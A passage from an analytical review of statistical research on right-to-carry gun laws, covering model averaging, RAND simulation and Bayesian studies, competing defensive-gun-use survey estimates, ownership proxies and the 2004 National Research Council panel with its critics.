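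With the remaining 312, they estimated the average effect over three years if every state had had a shall-issue law from 1998. The estimates ranged from a 15% decrease to a 26% increase for violent crime, and from a 19% decrease to a 35% increase for property crime. Roughly half were increases, but as with the shares in Commey's model, that fraction is not the probability that the law raises crime.

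Some choices mattered far more than others for violent crime:

| Choice | Difference in the estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Using instruments for the law and the arrest rate | 5.6 percentage points higher on average |
| Form of the law's effect | Largest decreases with a single shift, largest increases with the hybrid |
| Letting the effect vary between places | Highest on average if it varies with urbanization, lowest if it varies by region |
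| Using 36 population groups or 12 | Less than 1 point on average |
| Using national year effects or regional trends | 0.25 points on average |

Ayres and Donohue argued that Lott's 36 population variables were too many, and found that using fewer could turn an estimated increase into a decrease or the reverse. Across the whole set of models, however, the number of population variables hardly affected the estimates.

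Instruments are meant to deal with the possibility that crime influences which laws states pass. The estimated effect of the law was a fall in violent crime in almost all the models without instruments and a rise in most of the models with them. Durlauf and colleagues followed earlier researchers in using the Republican share of the presidential vote as the instrument for the law. That share is a doubtful instrument because a place that becomes more Republican may also lengthen prison sentences or hire more police. The models with instruments generally fitted the data better, but a better fit can't show that the instrument is valid.

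For property crime, the estimates depended most on how the model represented the law's effect. The single-shift models mostly gave increases, and the trend models mostly gave small decreases. The law was also more likely to raise both kinds of crime where more people owned guns. Durlauf and colleagues suggest that in such places the effect of extra guns on the street may outweigh any deterrence.

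Durlauf and colleagues reject population weights, which is relevant to the dispute between Donohue and his critics but doesn't settle it. Analysts often weight by population because crime rates in small counties vary more by chance. Durlauf and colleagues reply that the average county has over 100,000 people, so most of the unexplained variation comes from unmeasured local conditions, which don't average out in a large county. They also found that models with weights were more likely to show that the laws increased crime. But Donohue and colleagues defended weights as a way to measure total harm, and the objection about local conditions doesn't apply to that use.

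### Averaging the models

Instead of choosing one model, Durlauf and colleagues also averaged them. In Bayesian model averaging, each model's weight is

P(m | D) = P(D | m) × P(m) / Σ P(D | j) × P(j),

where the sum covers every model j in the set.

- P(m) is the probability the analyst gives model m before looking at the data. Durlauf and colleagues gave all models the same one.
- P(D | m) is how probable the observed data are under that model. It rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters.
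- P(m | D) is the model's probability after the analyst has taken the data into account.

The averaged effect is the sum of each model's estimate times its weight.

The best model for violent crime had a log score, ln P(D | m), of −11,289.88, and the second-best had −11,292.09. The difference of 2.21 means the data were about 9.1 times (exp(2.21)) as probable under the best model. It therefore received 90.1% of the weight and the second-best 9.9%, leaving almost nothing for the other 310. The top two models' estimates were increases of 4.30% and 4.25%, and the weighted average was 4.29%. The averaged estimate for individual years rose from about 2.1% in the first year to 6.4% in the third.

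The averaging largely amounts to choosing one model. A simple single-shift model without instruments, much like Lott and Mustard's main equation, scored −11,534.21, which is 244 below the best model. That gap makes the data more than 10¹⁰⁰ times less probable under the simple model. Such near-certainty is hard to take seriously because it depends on details nobody knows, such as the exact pattern of chance errors in the county data. The weights also measure how well a model explains crime overall rather than how well it isolates the effect of the law.

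Averaging also requires the analyst to state in advance how large the variables' effects are likely to be. When Durlauf and colleagues assumed a narrower range of effects, more complex models of violent crime ranked highest, and those models' estimates were very small and not statistically different from zero.

For property crime, a single hybrid model received almost all the weight. It estimated a 12% fall in the first year, which shrank to 8% by the third and eventually became an increase. Durlauf and colleagues warn that a hybrid model can produce an initial drop that never happened, the reverse of the false initial jump that Plassmann and Whitley described. If a law slows a fall in crime in stages, the model can show an immediate benefit even though the law only did harm.

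These averages show violent crime rising and property crime at first falling, the opposite of what Lott and Mustard reported, so they don't support the idea that criminals switched from violence to theft. Durlauf and colleagues still concluded that the evidence for either an increase or a decrease in crime was weak. That seems right, especially since none of their 624 models includes a measure of crack, although the data cover the whole crack epidemic. Averaging shows how the results depend on choices that differ between models, but it can't correct for a variable that all the models omit.

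### Tests with simulated laws

Schell and colleagues at the research organization RAND argue that researchers should discard estimates based on wrong assumptions instead of averaging them with better ones. Most studies of gun laws use much the same data, so when their results conflict, some must rest on wrong assumptions. To find out which methods are reliable, Schell and colleagues tested them on imaginary laws whose effects they already knew.

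Researchers took real firearm deaths by state from 1979 to 2014 and assigned an imaginary law to randomly chosen states on random dates. In some simulations the law had no effect, and in others they raised or lowered the recorded deaths by a known amount after it began. They also varied whether three, 15 or 35 states adopted the law and whether its effect was immediate or phased in over five years. They generated 5,000 simulated datasets for each of the 18 combinations.

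A sound statistical method should wrongly report an effect for about 5% of laws that do nothing, but several common methods did so about ten times as often. The usual corrections to the margin of error often failed to fix this and sometimes made it worse. Taking the logarithm of the death rate, as Lott and Mustard did with crime rates, also caused errors. The methods were tested on gun deaths by state, so the results don't directly show which ones work for robberies by county.

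Most of the methods also had only about a 10% chance of correctly detecting the effect of a law that changed deaths by the equivalent of 1,000 a year nationwide. Suppose a law raises deaths by 3% and the estimate has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, which gives about the same chance of detection. The estimate is then statistically significant only if it is above 9% or below −9%. Every significant estimate is therefore at least three times the size of the true effect, and about one in twenty has the wrong sign. If journals mainly publish significant results, readers will mainly see exaggerated estimates.

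The best method was a negative binomial model, which is designed for counts such as deaths. It accounts for the previous year's death rate and estimates how deaths change after a law begins, instead of comparing the average for all the years before the law with the average for all the years after. Schell and colleagues judged that it also protected best against omitted variables.

Testing methods in simulations is a better way to choose one than comparing how well each fits the data, because the researchers could check the answers. But legislatures don't pass laws at random, so a method that performs well in the simulations can still give a wrong answer if something else changes when states adopt real laws.

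### Probabilities instead of significance

A legislator deciding on a carry law wants to know how likely the law is to increase deaths, but a significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the law had no effect. Strnad argued in *Should Legal Empiricists Go Bayesian?* (2007) that Bayesian methods connect results much more naturally to the questions behind legal research. He noted that researchers in medicine and engineering often used these methods, while legal researchers almost never did.

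RAND's researchers first applied these methods to gun laws in *Changes in Firearm Mortality Following the Implementation of State Laws Regulating Firearm Access and Storage* (Schell, Cefalu and colleagues, 2020), which covered right-to-carry laws, stand-your-ground laws and laws on keeping guns away from children. Schell, Smart and colleagues (2024) extended the work to ten policies and deaths through 2019 in *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*. They registered their data sources, methods and main comparisons in advance, which is probably the best available protection against choosing a specification because of its results.

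They began by assuming that each policy was equally likely to raise or lower gun deaths and, based on a survey of experts, that it probably wouldn't change them by more than about 20%. Five years after states loosened their concealed-carry rules, the estimates were:

| Outcome | Estimated change | Range with 80% probability | Probability of fewer deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firearm deaths | +5% | −1% to +11% | 16% |
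| Firearm homicides | +8% | −2% to +19% | 15% |
| Firearm suicides | +4% | −2% to +10% | 19% |

The table suggests that looser carry rules probably increased gun deaths but may not have. None of these results would count as significant by the usual standard, but that doesn't show the laws made no difference, as many readers would assume. The homicide figure is the most relevant to the deterrence argument, which doesn't concern suicide.

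Two readers who start with different assumptions can accept the same study and still disagree, though by less than before. For all firearm deaths, the evidence moved the odds of an increase from even to about 5 to 1, a probability of 84%. A reader who had thought a decrease four times as likely as an increase would now put that probability at about 57%.

The study's largest estimates are for combinations of laws. States that restricted carrying, limited stand-your-ground rights and required safe storage around children had an estimated 13% fewer gun deaths than states that did none of these, with a 99% probability of some reduction. But the child-access laws alone account for about 6 percentage points of that, and citing the 13% as the effect of carry laws more than doubles the study's estimate for them.

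The 84% also depends on the model. Schell and colleagues controlled for gun ownership, political control, violent crime, imprisonment and income inequality, which they considered the most serious possible confounders. They state that their probabilities don't include uncertainty about the data or the model itself. If states that loosened their carry rules also tended to cut police budgets in the same years, and those cuts led to more killings, the model could attribute the deaths to the carry laws.

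## Surveys, gun ownership measures and individual records

Most of the estimates so far depend on the date a state changed its law, which is only a rough guide to exposure (how many guns people carry). Exposure can change without a new law or stay the same after one.

American Rifleman's *A New Armed Citizen Survey That is Endlessly Fascinating—and Politically Incorrect* (2026) describes two national surveys by William English of Georgetown University. The share of gun owners who sometimes carry a handgun for self-defense rose from 56.2% in 2021 to 70.0% in 2026. Several states dropped their permit requirements in those years, but we can't tell from the surveys how much of the rise this explains. In 2026, 36.0% of owners said they wanted to carry but that local law forbade it, although by then every state had to issue permits to people who met its criteria. Some may have been thinking of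 places that ban guns. Others may have been wrong about the law, and people who haven't heard of a new law won't change their behavior because of it.

People also carry guns illegally. Kleck and Gertz (1995), in *Armed Resistance to Crime*, found that 27% of defensive gun uses happened well away from home, where the defender must have carried the gun in public, and another 36% happened near home. Fewer than 4% of adults had a carry permit at the time, even in states like Florida that issued them freely, so most people who carried in public were probably breaking the law. Giving these people permits makes their carrying legal but doesn't increase the number of guns carried in public.

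### Two counts of defensive gun use

A defensive gun use is an incident in which someone uses a gun for protection, whether or not anyone fires it. To estimate how often this happens, Kleck and Gertz hired a polling firm to telephone randomly chosen households in early 1993. Interviewers asked 4,977 anonymous adults whether they or anyone in their household had used a gun for protection in the past five years, and then whether this had happened in the past twelve months. An incident counted only if the defender at least mentioned the gun or pointed it at someone.

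About 1.33% of Kleck and Gertz's sample reported personally using a gun defensively in the past year, which implied about 2.5 million defensive uses nationwide. When the researchers left out doubtful reports, the estimate fell to about 2.2 million. The higher figure depends on about 66 people, each representing nearly 39,000 defensive uses.

The National Crime Victimization Survey produces a far lower count. Its interviewers first ask people whether they have been victims of certain crimes. Only victims hear the next question, which is whether they did anything to protect themselves, and nobody asks directly about guns. The National Research Council's *Firearms and Violence* (2005) compares the two designs:

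| | National Crime Victimization Survey | Kleck and Gertz |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewers | Census Bureau staff, working for the Justice Department | A private polling firm |
| Sample | About 100,000 people aged 12 and over | 4,977 adults |
| Who hears the self-defense question | People who report a crime against them | Everyone |
| Period | Past six months | Past year and past five years |
| Response rate | About 95% | 61% of numbers where a person answered |
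| Defensive gun uses per year | 116,398 | 2,549,862 |

The estimates differ by a factor of nearly 22. Kleck and Gertz argue that the crime survey misses almost all defensive gun uses because victims would have to volunteer them to a federal employee who knows their names. In 1992, 88% of the violent crimes in that survey happened away from the victim's home, where having a gun was usually illegal.

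Differences in the questions explain part of the gap. In an experiment that the National Research Council describes, McDowall and colleagues asked 3,006 people both sets of questions in random order. The crime survey's questions produced about a third as many reports of defensive gun use. If that ratio held nationally, a gap of about a factor of seven would remain unexplained. The ratio is only a rough guide because the sample deliberately included extra gun owners.

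### How a 1% error rate can produce most of the total

The public-health researcher David Hemenway argued in *Survey Research and Self-Defense Gun Use* (1997) that most of the estimated 2.5 million defensive gun uses could be mistakes. Suppose five of 5,000 people surveyed used a gun defensively in the past year and say so. If 1% of the other 4,995 wrongly answer yes, they add about 50 false reports. The total is then 55, eleven times the true number, and 91% of the reports are false.

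The same error rate has little effect on the estimate when the event is common. If 2,500 of the 5,000 people own a car, a 1% error rate among the rest adds 25 false owners, and a similar number of real owners who wrongly answer no would cancel them out. When the event is rare, the errors can't cancel because there are almost no real cases to miss.

In general, the measured rate is

p × s + (1 − p) × f,

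where p is the true rate, s is the share of real users who report it, and f is the share of everyone else who wrongly report one. If the crime survey's count were correct, about 0.06% of adults would use a gun defensively each year. With s equal to 1, an f of about 1.27% would then be enough to produce Kleck and Gertz's 1.33%. In their sample, that means 63 mistaken answers out of 4,977.

Honest respondents can make such errors. They may remember an incident from two years ago as having happened last year, which survey researchers call telescoping, or mistake a harmless stranger for a burglar. A survey asking companies whether an AI model had stopped or caused a break-in would have the same problem.

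False positives can also inflate survey estimates of harm from guns. HICRC (2026), the Harvard research center where Hemenway works, lists the total number of stolen guns as one example. Donohue and colleagues used such a survey to estimate that carriers lose about 100,000 guns a year to theft, so anyone who rejects the 2.5 million figure for Hemenway's reasons should also treat theirs with caution.

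### Kleck and Gertz's reply

Kleck and Gertz (1997), in *The Illegitimacy of One-Sided Speculation*, replied that Hemenway had considered only false positives. Some people who used a gun will deny it, they argued, and these false negatives could outnumber the false positives. A respondent had to give as many as 19 consistent answers to invent an incident but could conceal one with a single "no". Almost all the interviewers remembered people who fell silent at the key question, or asked who wanted to know, and then answered no.

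They gave an example with 5,000 respondents, in which 48 of the 96 real users deny it and ten other people make false claims. They said the survey would measure a rate of 1.32%, when the true rate was 1.92%. But 48 honest users and ten false claims make only 1.16%. Reaching 1.32% requires 18 false claims. Their argument still holds with that correction, because the survey would underestimate the true rate even though more than a quarter of its reports were false.

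Kleck and Gertz's best evidence comes from drug tests, which can expose both false denials and false claims of use. In one study of 114 people under arrest, hair analysis found cocaine in 85, of whom 61 had denied using it. None of the other 29 had falsely claimed to use it. This shows that people conceal illegal acts, but it is weak evidence against Hemenway's error rate. Even if 1.3% of non-users made false claims, there would be a 68% chance of finding none among 29 people. In another study that Kleck and Gertz cite, one of 86 people reported drug use that the hair test didn't confirm. That is 1.2%, almost the 1.3% that Hemenway's argument requires, though Kleck and Gertz considered such errors close to nonexistent.

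Kleck and Gertz are more convincing when they argue that people weren't inventing heroic stories. Only one defender in six reported facing an adversary with a gun, and only 8% claimed to have wounded anyone. They also address telescoping, citing a Census Bureau study in which victims wrongly moved 21% of slightly older crimes into the past year. Correcting for an error of that size would reduce their estimate of 2.5 million only to about 2.1 million. Neither argument covers people who mistook a harmless encounter for a threat.

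Hemenway also noted that the survey implied defenders thought they had wounded or killed about 207,000 people a year, while emergency rooms treated only about 100,000 people for nonfatal gunshot wounds. Kleck and Gertz answered that wounded criminals avoid hospitals and that the 207,000 figure came from only 17 reports. They also suspected that some defenders only assumed they had hit someone. They are probably right about that, but it means that people honestly describing a real event still got an important detail wrong.

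At least 19 other surveys have produced estimates statistically similar to Kleck and Gertz's. This agreement did not reassure the National Research Council panel, because surveys with the same weakness will repeat the same error. The panel knew of no factual basis for deciding which side was right about reporting errors. Low participation adds to the doubt, since the panel calculated that Kleck and Gertz's true response rate could have been as low as 14% if many of the unanswered numbers belonged to eligible households.

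### Estimates since 2021

The newest surveys are much larger but haven't resolved the dispute. *2021 National Firearms Survey* (English 2022) surveyed about 54,000 adults online and identified 16,708 gun owners, whose answers implied 1.67 million defensive uses a year. *Brief of Amici Curiae* (English 2026), a Supreme Court filing against bans on certain rifles, estimates 2.2 million from a second survey, of 51,398 adults.

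A larger sample reduces chance variation, but a 1% error rate distorts the estimate as much among 50,000 people as among 5,000. English also required people to confirm how many guns they owned, which removes some careless answers about ownership but can't show whether a defensive incident took place. His question was also broad enough to include incidents in which the owner neither fired nor displayed the gun, and 8.4% of the incidents in the 2026 survey involved animals.

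The flyingpenguin blog post *2026 National Firearms Survey of AR-15 Hunters Who Don't Exist* compares the 36 million hunters implied by the survey with a federal count of 14 million. If the comparison is fair, the survey overstates even a fairly common activity, perhaps because keen gun owners are more likely to join its panel.

For *Lifetime and Past-Year Defensive Gun Use* (2025), Anestis, Burke and colleagues instead asked 3,000 adults with access to a gun about specific acts. Of these adults, 91.7% said they had never told a threatening person that they had a gun, shown it or fired it. The other 8.3% had done at least one of these things, which is less than a quarter of the rate in English's 2026 survey, where 37.6% of owners reported ever using a gun defensively. In the past year, 20 people had told someone threatening them about a gun, 20 had shown one, nine had fired near the person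 and five had fired at them.

Anestis and colleagues call such incidents rare, but their figures are far above the crime survey's. They estimate that about 98 million American adults have a gun at home, according to ScienceBlog. Scaled up to that population, 20 people out of 3,000 represent about 650,000 adults a year, and all 54 answers would represent about 1.8 million if nobody gave more than one. Anestis and colleagues cite a recent analysis of the crime survey that found only 61,000 to 65,000 incidents a year. Their own estimate that people fire at a threat about 196,000 times a year is based on five answers, or three according to the paper's text, so a few mistaken answers could account for all of it.

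For carry laws, where these incidents happen matters as much as how many there are. American Rifleman reports that only 11.7% of the defensive uses in English's 2026 survey, or about 257,000 of his estimated 2.2 million, took place in public. Most of the others happened in or around the owner's home, where people can usually have a gun without a carry permit. Even the highest estimates therefore provide much more evidence about the value of owning a gun than about carrying one.

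A count of defensive gun uses also doesn't measure how much harm the guns prevented. In the crime survey, 12.8% of robbery victims who defended themselves with a gun were injured, compared with 30.2% of all robbery victims. The gun may have protected them, but victims who had time to reach for one may also have faced slower or less determined robbers.

### Magazine sales, suicides and homicide rates

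Some economists have studied whether places with more gun owners have more killings, instead of asking people about incidents. This avoids false reports and measures the net result, including any deterrence. But the United States has no national register of gun owners, so the economists need a stand-in for ownership.

In *More Guns, More Crime* (2001), Mark Duggan used state and county sales of the magazine *Guns & Ammo* to measure gun ownership. He found that homicides rose after sales did, and that nearly all of the increase was in gun homicides. After 1993, gun homicides fell more than other homicides, and falling gun ownership could explain about a third of the difference. He also found that sales didn't rise after states adopted right-to-carry laws, and that crime fell no more in counties with many gun owners than in counties with few. If existing owners had started carrying more and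 deterred criminals, crime should have fallen most in the counties with many owners.

Philip Cook and Jens Ludwig measured gun ownership by the share of suicides that involve a gun, since people tend to use what they have at home. *The Social Costs of Gun Ownership* (2006) covers 20 years of data and estimates that 10% more gun ownership leads to 1% to 3% more homicides. If the share of households with guns rose from 40% to 44%, for example, a county with 100 homicides a year would have one to three more. Again, the increase was entirely in killings with guns.

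Reverse causation could produce these results even if guns caused no killings, because people who fear violence may buy guns. Duggan, Cook and Ludwig all compared homicides with gun ownership in earlier years. This accounts for people who buy guns after a wave of murders, but not for people who buy them because they expect one. If a gang moves into a neighborhood and the residents arm themselves before the worst of the shooting, their guns will appear to have caused it. On the other hand, magazine sales and suicides are imprecise measures of ownership, and random errors in them would make any real effect look smaller.

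Neither proxy for gun ownership measures whether people carry their guns. Both may include a hunter's locked rifle but miss a stolen pistol that a teenager carries. The two studies are therefore good evidence against the general claim that more gun ownership reduces homicide, but weaker evidence about the effect of letting existing owners carry their guns in public.

### People who live with handgun owners

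Individual records can show who was at risk and whether a gun was in the home beforehand. Early studies compared homicide victims with similar people who had not been killed. Kellermann and colleagues (1993) found that the odds of being killed at home were 2.7 times as high for people with a gun in the house, and concluded that people should not keep one. The National Research Council panel rejected that conclusion because people don't acquire guns at random. It also warned that small errors in reported gun ownership could badly distort the result.

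Studdert and colleagues (2022) solved the second of these problems by using official records of handgun purchases. In *Homicide Deaths Among Adult Cohabitants of Handgun Owners in California, 2004 to 2016*, they followed 17.6 million adults who did not own handguns. About 595,000 of them began living with a handgun owner during the study. This group died by homicide at 2.33 times the rate of people who lived with non-owners. Their rate of being shot dead at home by a spouse or partner was about seven times as high, and 84% of the people killed this way were women.

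Reverse causation may explain some of the higher risk, since a family that receives threats may buy a handgun and then suffer the attack it feared. It explains killings by partners poorly, because a woman afraid of her husband wouldn't be safer if he bought a gun. But violent men may be more likely to buy guns and might have killed without them. California's background checks should have excluded some of the most dangerous buyers, so this tendency is less likely to explain a sevenfold difference.

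The study doesn't support the idea that a handgun protects the other people in the home. It doesn't test Lott and Mustard's claim that guns in public deter robbers, so its findings and their claim could both be true. Right-to-carry laws would add to the danger at home only if they led more people to buy handguns, and Duggan's magazine data suggest they did not.

### The Memphis permit database

In December 2008, a Memphis newspaper, *The Commercial Appeal*, published a searchable online database of people with Tennessee handgun-carry permits. It listed names, ages and zip codes, and soon attracted wide publicity. Alessandro Acquisti and Catherine Tucker realized they could use it to test whether criminals respond to who is armed, because it had changed what burglars could find out about guns but not the number of guns.

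*Guns, Privacy, and Crime* (2022) reports that after a newspaper publicized a database of gun permits, burglaries fell in zip codes with many permit holders and rose in those with few. Reverse causation is unlikely to explain this, since the residents had obtained their permits beforehand. Burglars also like to steal guns, so the database could have attracted them to permit holders' neighborhoods, but fear of being shot apparently mattered more.

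This is some of the most direct evidence for deterrence in the dispute, but it comes from one city during a recession. If foreclosures were emptying houses mainly in neighborhoods with few permit holders, burglaries might have shifted there anyway. The database also didn't reliably show which homes had guns, because people can keep a gun at home without a carry permit.

Even if the database caused the shift, the result resembles the Mexican LoJack program more than the American one. Burglars learned which areas to avoid and apparently went elsewhere, so permit holders gained partly because burglaries moved to their neighbors. The Memphis study suggests that burglars respond to information about who has guns, but it can't show how strongly they respond to guns when they lack that information, as with concealed carry.

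### What prisoners reported

Wright and Rossi's survey of prisoners also asked about encounters with armed victims. Kleck and Gertz quote its finding that 34% had been "scared off, shot at, wounded or captured by an armed victim," and conclude that the experience was not rare for criminals.

That figure covers a whole criminal career, so it is consistent with even a very low rate of armed resistance. If each prisoner had confronted 50 victims, and each victim had a 0.8% chance of using a gun, a prisoner's chance of meeting at least one victim who used a gun would be 1 − 0.992⁵⁰, or about 33%. The 0.8% rate comes from the victim survey that Donohue and colleagues cite. The prisoners' answers therefore don't support Kleck and Gertz's count of defensive gun uses over the much lower one.

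About four in ten prisoners also said that they had at some point decided against a crime because they knew or believed the victim had a gun. This is valuable evidence that deterrence happens. But prisoners may exaggerate or misremember, and the survey missed people who had avoided crime altogether because they feared armed victims. It also didn't establish whether the prisoners who held back then chose another victim.

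## How expert panels judged the conflicting gun studies

Legislators and judges rarely have time to check regressions, so they often rely on expert panels to weigh conflicting studies. Two American reviews of gun research reached different conclusions about carry laws. In 2004, a National Research Council panel found no credible evidence that right-to-carry laws either increased or decreased violent crime. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) reported that by January 2023 there was "supportive" evidence, RAND's highest grade, that shall-issue laws increase gun violence. New studies probably explain part of the difference, but the two groups also had different rules for deciding what the evidence could show.

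### The 2004 panel and its first checks

The panel had 15 members from fields such as economics, criminology and psychiatry. One was Steven Levitt, co-author of the American LoJack study. John Pepper, who later worked with Manski on the bounds for Virginia, directed the panel's study. *The Impact of Right to Carry Laws and the NRC Report* reports 16 academic members and a split of 15 to 1 over carry laws, but the panel's roster lists only 15 members, which makes the split 14 to 1.

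The panel's job was to judge the research on gun violence and its prevention, not to recommend policy, according to the National Academies' *Data on Firearms and Violence Too Weak to Settle Policy Debates* (2004). The panel held four workshops in 2001 and 2002. Speakers included Lott, Kleck, Hemenway, and staff from the National Rifle Association and the Brady Center, a gun-control group.

The National Research Council's panel devoted a chapter, *Right-to-Carry Laws*, to the dispute that Lott and Mustard had started. It set aside complaints about who had funded Lott, because he gave his data and computer programs to anyone who asked, so others could check his work. The original data no longer existed, but using Lott's reconstruction of them, the panel estimated that the laws reduced murder by 7.3%, close to the 7.7% in his book. With a corrected dataset for the same years, the estimated fall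 in murder grew to 9.0%, while the estimated fall in violent crime shrank from 4.9% to 1.8% and was no longer statistically significant.

Published estimates for individual states differed even more. Black and Nagin had estimated that murder rose by 72% in West Virginia. Plassmann and Tideman, who used a model designed for counts and included small counties, estimated a rise of 5%, which could easily be due to chance. But Black and Nagin's sample included only one county in West Virginia, and the two studies gave similar estimates for Florida, where murder fell by 28% in one and 24% in the other. The panel acknowledged that it had concentrated on conflicting results, although several independent researchers had confirmed Lott's. This selection makes the published studies a poor measure of how much researchers disagree, so the panel's own reruns are better evidence.

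### Dropping the control variables

For these reruns, the panel used Lott and Mustard's models and corrected county data through 2000. Sixteen more states had adopted right-to-carry laws since the original study. The single-shift model gave these estimates, with standard errors in parentheses:

| Data | Control variables | Murder | Violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–1992 | Yes | −9.0% (1.7) | −1.8% (1.1) |
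| 1977–2000 | Yes | −8.3% (1.1) | +4.1% (0.7) |
| 1977–1992 | No | −1.2% (2.7) | −0.1% (1.3) |
| 1977–2000 | No | −2.0% (1.5) | +12.9% (0.8) |

With the control variables included, adding more years of data changed the estimated effect on violent crime from a small fall to a rise. Of nine crime categories, only murder fell significantly, and seven rose significantly. If the model were right, the extra years should have changed the estimates only by chance. The panel suspected that the model could not account for the national rise in crime before the early 1990s and the fall afterwards.

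Without control variables such as income, age, race and arrests, the estimated fall in murder shrank from 8.3% to 2.0%, which was within the margin of error. The panel left them out to check whether murder had fallen in adopting states relative to the rest of the country before any adjustment, and it found no clear fall. It did not claim that this was the right way to estimate the law's effect.

This check shows that the estimated benefit comes almost entirely from the adjustments. The 8.3% could still be right, because a simple comparison can hide a real benefit as easily as it can create a false one, as the crack epidemic showed. But anyone who believes the 8.3% also has to believe that Lott and Mustard chose the right control variables, including an arrest rate calculated from the same crime figures that the model is meant to explain.

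### Limiting the trend model to five years

The trend model seemed kinder to Lott. In the data through 2000, it still showed crime growing more slowly after states adopted the laws. To see when the improvement happened, the panel reran the model with fewer years after adoption. These are the estimated changes in the yearly growth of crime, in percentage points:

| Years included, counting the year of adoption | Murder | Violent crime |
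|---|---|---|
| All | −2.03 (0.26) | −0.95 (0.18) |
| Six | −1.11 (0.42) | −0.97 (0.29) |
| Five | +0.05 (0.50) | −0.65 (0.35) |
| Four | +0.48 (0.63) | −0.27 (0.44) |

The estimate for murder turned positive at five years, but 0.05 points with a standard error of 0.50 is effectively zero. The change in sign matters less than the size of the change from the full-data estimate of −2.03. The panel's standard errors give the five-year estimate a range of about −0.9 to +1.0, which excludes the full-data figure. Under the trend model, the slope should be roughly the same in the first five years as in later ones.

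When the panel estimated the laws' effect separately for each year after adoption, the large falls in crime appeared at about year nine. The 16 states that adopted the laws between 1993 and 1999 had at most seven years of experience with them by 2000, so those falls came only from states that had adopted earlier. Ayres and Donohue had suspected this weakness in the late declines.

Deterrence could still build up slowly as more people get permits. Moody and Marvell's complaint that five years is an arbitrary limit applies here too, since adding a sixth year produces a significant fall in murder. The check is therefore stronger evidence against the trend model than against deterrence. But a longer delay leaves more time for something else to have reduced crime, and the model can't be used to separate that from deterrence.

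The panel concluded that the existing research could not establish whether the laws affected crime. It doubted that more studies of the same kind would persuade anyone unless many more states adopted or repealed such laws. It suggested that researchers measure how many people actually carry guns and survey criminals about their behavior.

### Wilson's dissent on murder

James Q. Wilson, a political scientist on the panel, accepted the rest of the report but thought the evidence showed that right-to-carry laws reduced murder. *The Non-Smoking Gun* (Smith 2005), an article published by the NRA, quotes his dissent at length. Wilson pointed out that Lott's murder result had held up in almost every reanalysis the panel tried, and he couldn't see why his colleagues called it fragile. He wrote that the best evidence was that these laws "impose no costs but may confer benefits."

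Wilson had a reasonable case on murder. Both models estimated a statistically significant fall in murder when they included the control variables, and he was right that a regression without them is not a serious alternative. Murder figures are also more reliable than those for other crimes.

Wilson's claim that the laws do no harm is much harder to defend. The regression that showed 8.3% fewer murders also showed 4.1% more violent crime, along with significant increases in robbery, aggravated assault and every type of property crime. Wilson needed a reason to trust the model on murder while dismissing its other results, because if those results made the model look unreliable, they also cast doubt on its murder estimate.

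The other members answered Wilson in the National Research Council's *Committee Response to Wilson's Dissent* (2005). They conceded that most estimates for murder were negative, but pointed out that several were positive and many were not statistically significant. They argued that some of the published results had to be wrong because they contradicted each other, and that Wilson had not said how to identify the right ones. Wilson had also suggested that Lott's findings might depend on how crime trends changed in the 1990s. They replied that every model in the dispute assumes a constant effect over time, so all the models were wrong if he was right.

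That last reply is convincing, but the panel overstated its case when it said the evidence on murder was not noticeably different from the evidence on other crimes. When it reran the two models with control variables and all the years of data, murder was the only crime that fell significantly in both. Its better argument was that agreement between two models means little if both use the same data and the same doubtful control variables.

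### Whether regression could ever settle the question

Horowitz (2005) was more pessimistic than the rest of the majority. In *Statistical Issues in the Evaluation of the Effects of Right-to-Carry Laws*, he argued that researchers were unlikely ever to settle the question with data on laws that states had chosen for themselves. The panel published his paper as an appendix to encourage discussion, without adopting all of it.

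Horowitz first argues that no test can confirm that an analyst has chosen the right control variables, because the right choice depends on counterfactuals that nobody can observe. Adding every available variable doesn't solve the problem, because an unnecessary one can create bias.

His second argument applies even if everyone agrees on the variables. Ideally, an analyst would compare counties that match on all of them but have different laws. But 50 variables, each split only into high and low, have more than a quadrillion (2⁵⁰) combinations. About 3,000 counties observed for 24 years provide only around 73,000 observations, so almost no county has a match. Analysts therefore have to assume a simple relationship, such as a straight line, between each variable and crime.

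Horowitz used data on homelessness to show how much a result can depend on the assumed form of a variable. In a regression that included each city's rental vacancy rate, cities with rent control had an estimated 3.17 more homeless people per 1,000 residents, a statistically significant difference. When he used the same data but replaced the vacancy rate with one divided by the vacancy rate, the estimate for rent control became −1.65 and was no longer significant. The second regression instead suggested that homelessness was higher where few apartments were vacant.

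None of the carry-law models the panel examined passed a standard test of whether they had the right mathematical form. An analyst could keep trying models until one passed, but Horowitz warned that the usual margins of error would then be meaningless.

His argument is strong against the county regressions of the time, but it doesn't rule out learning from better comparisons. He cites a test in which Donohue found that crime levels already differed in states that would later adopt the laws, even after adjusting for many variables. Such a test can show that a set of control variables is wrong, though it can't prove that one is right. Later researchers applied the same idea by checking crime trends before each law began. A study that passes this check is still uncertain, but it deserves more trust than one that fails.

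### Aneja, Donohue and Zhang's corrections

Abhay Aneja, John Donohue and Alexandria Zhang agreed with the panel's verdict but thought the panel had made Wilson's dissent possible by publishing faulty estimates. In *The Impact of Right to Carry Laws and the NRC Report*, they found errors in the data Lott had supplied. The data put Philadelphia's law six years too early and Idaho's a year too late. County codes were missing for 1999 and 2000, so the panel's regressions left out both years, and its results "through 2000" ended in 1998.

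They built a new dataset that ran through 2000 but left out 1993, because that year's crime figures had a known fault. They also determined more precisely when each law took effect. Using each crime's own arrest rate had put the crime they were trying to explain on both sides of the equation, so they used the previous year's arrest rate for violent or property crime as a whole instead.

With these changes, the estimated fall in murder shrank from 8.3% to 1.1%, with a standard error of 7.2 points. In the trend model, the estimated fall was 0.08 points a year, with a standard error of 0.82. Neither of Wilson's two agreeing results could still be distinguished from zero. Aneja and colleagues made several changes at once, so readers can't tell which one mattered most.

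They also rejected the panel's advice on standard errors. The panel had agreed with Lott that there was no need for clustering, the usual adjustment when counties in the same state share the same law.

Aneja and colleagues tested this with imaginary laws, much as RAND's researchers did later. They gave every state a random adoption date, ran a regression that allowed for both a jump and a change in trend, and repeated this 1,000 times. A sound method should show a significant effect on murder in about 5% of trials. Without clustering, the jump was significant in 46% of trials and the change in trend in 68%. With clustering, the figures fell to 9% and 13%. The panel's method therefore produced far too many false positives, and even the corrected one produced somewhat too many.

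Better standard errors alone would probably have removed the support for Wilson's position. With the standard error that Aneja and colleagues found in their version, the panel's estimate of −8.3% would be consistent with anything from a 22% fall to a 6% rise.

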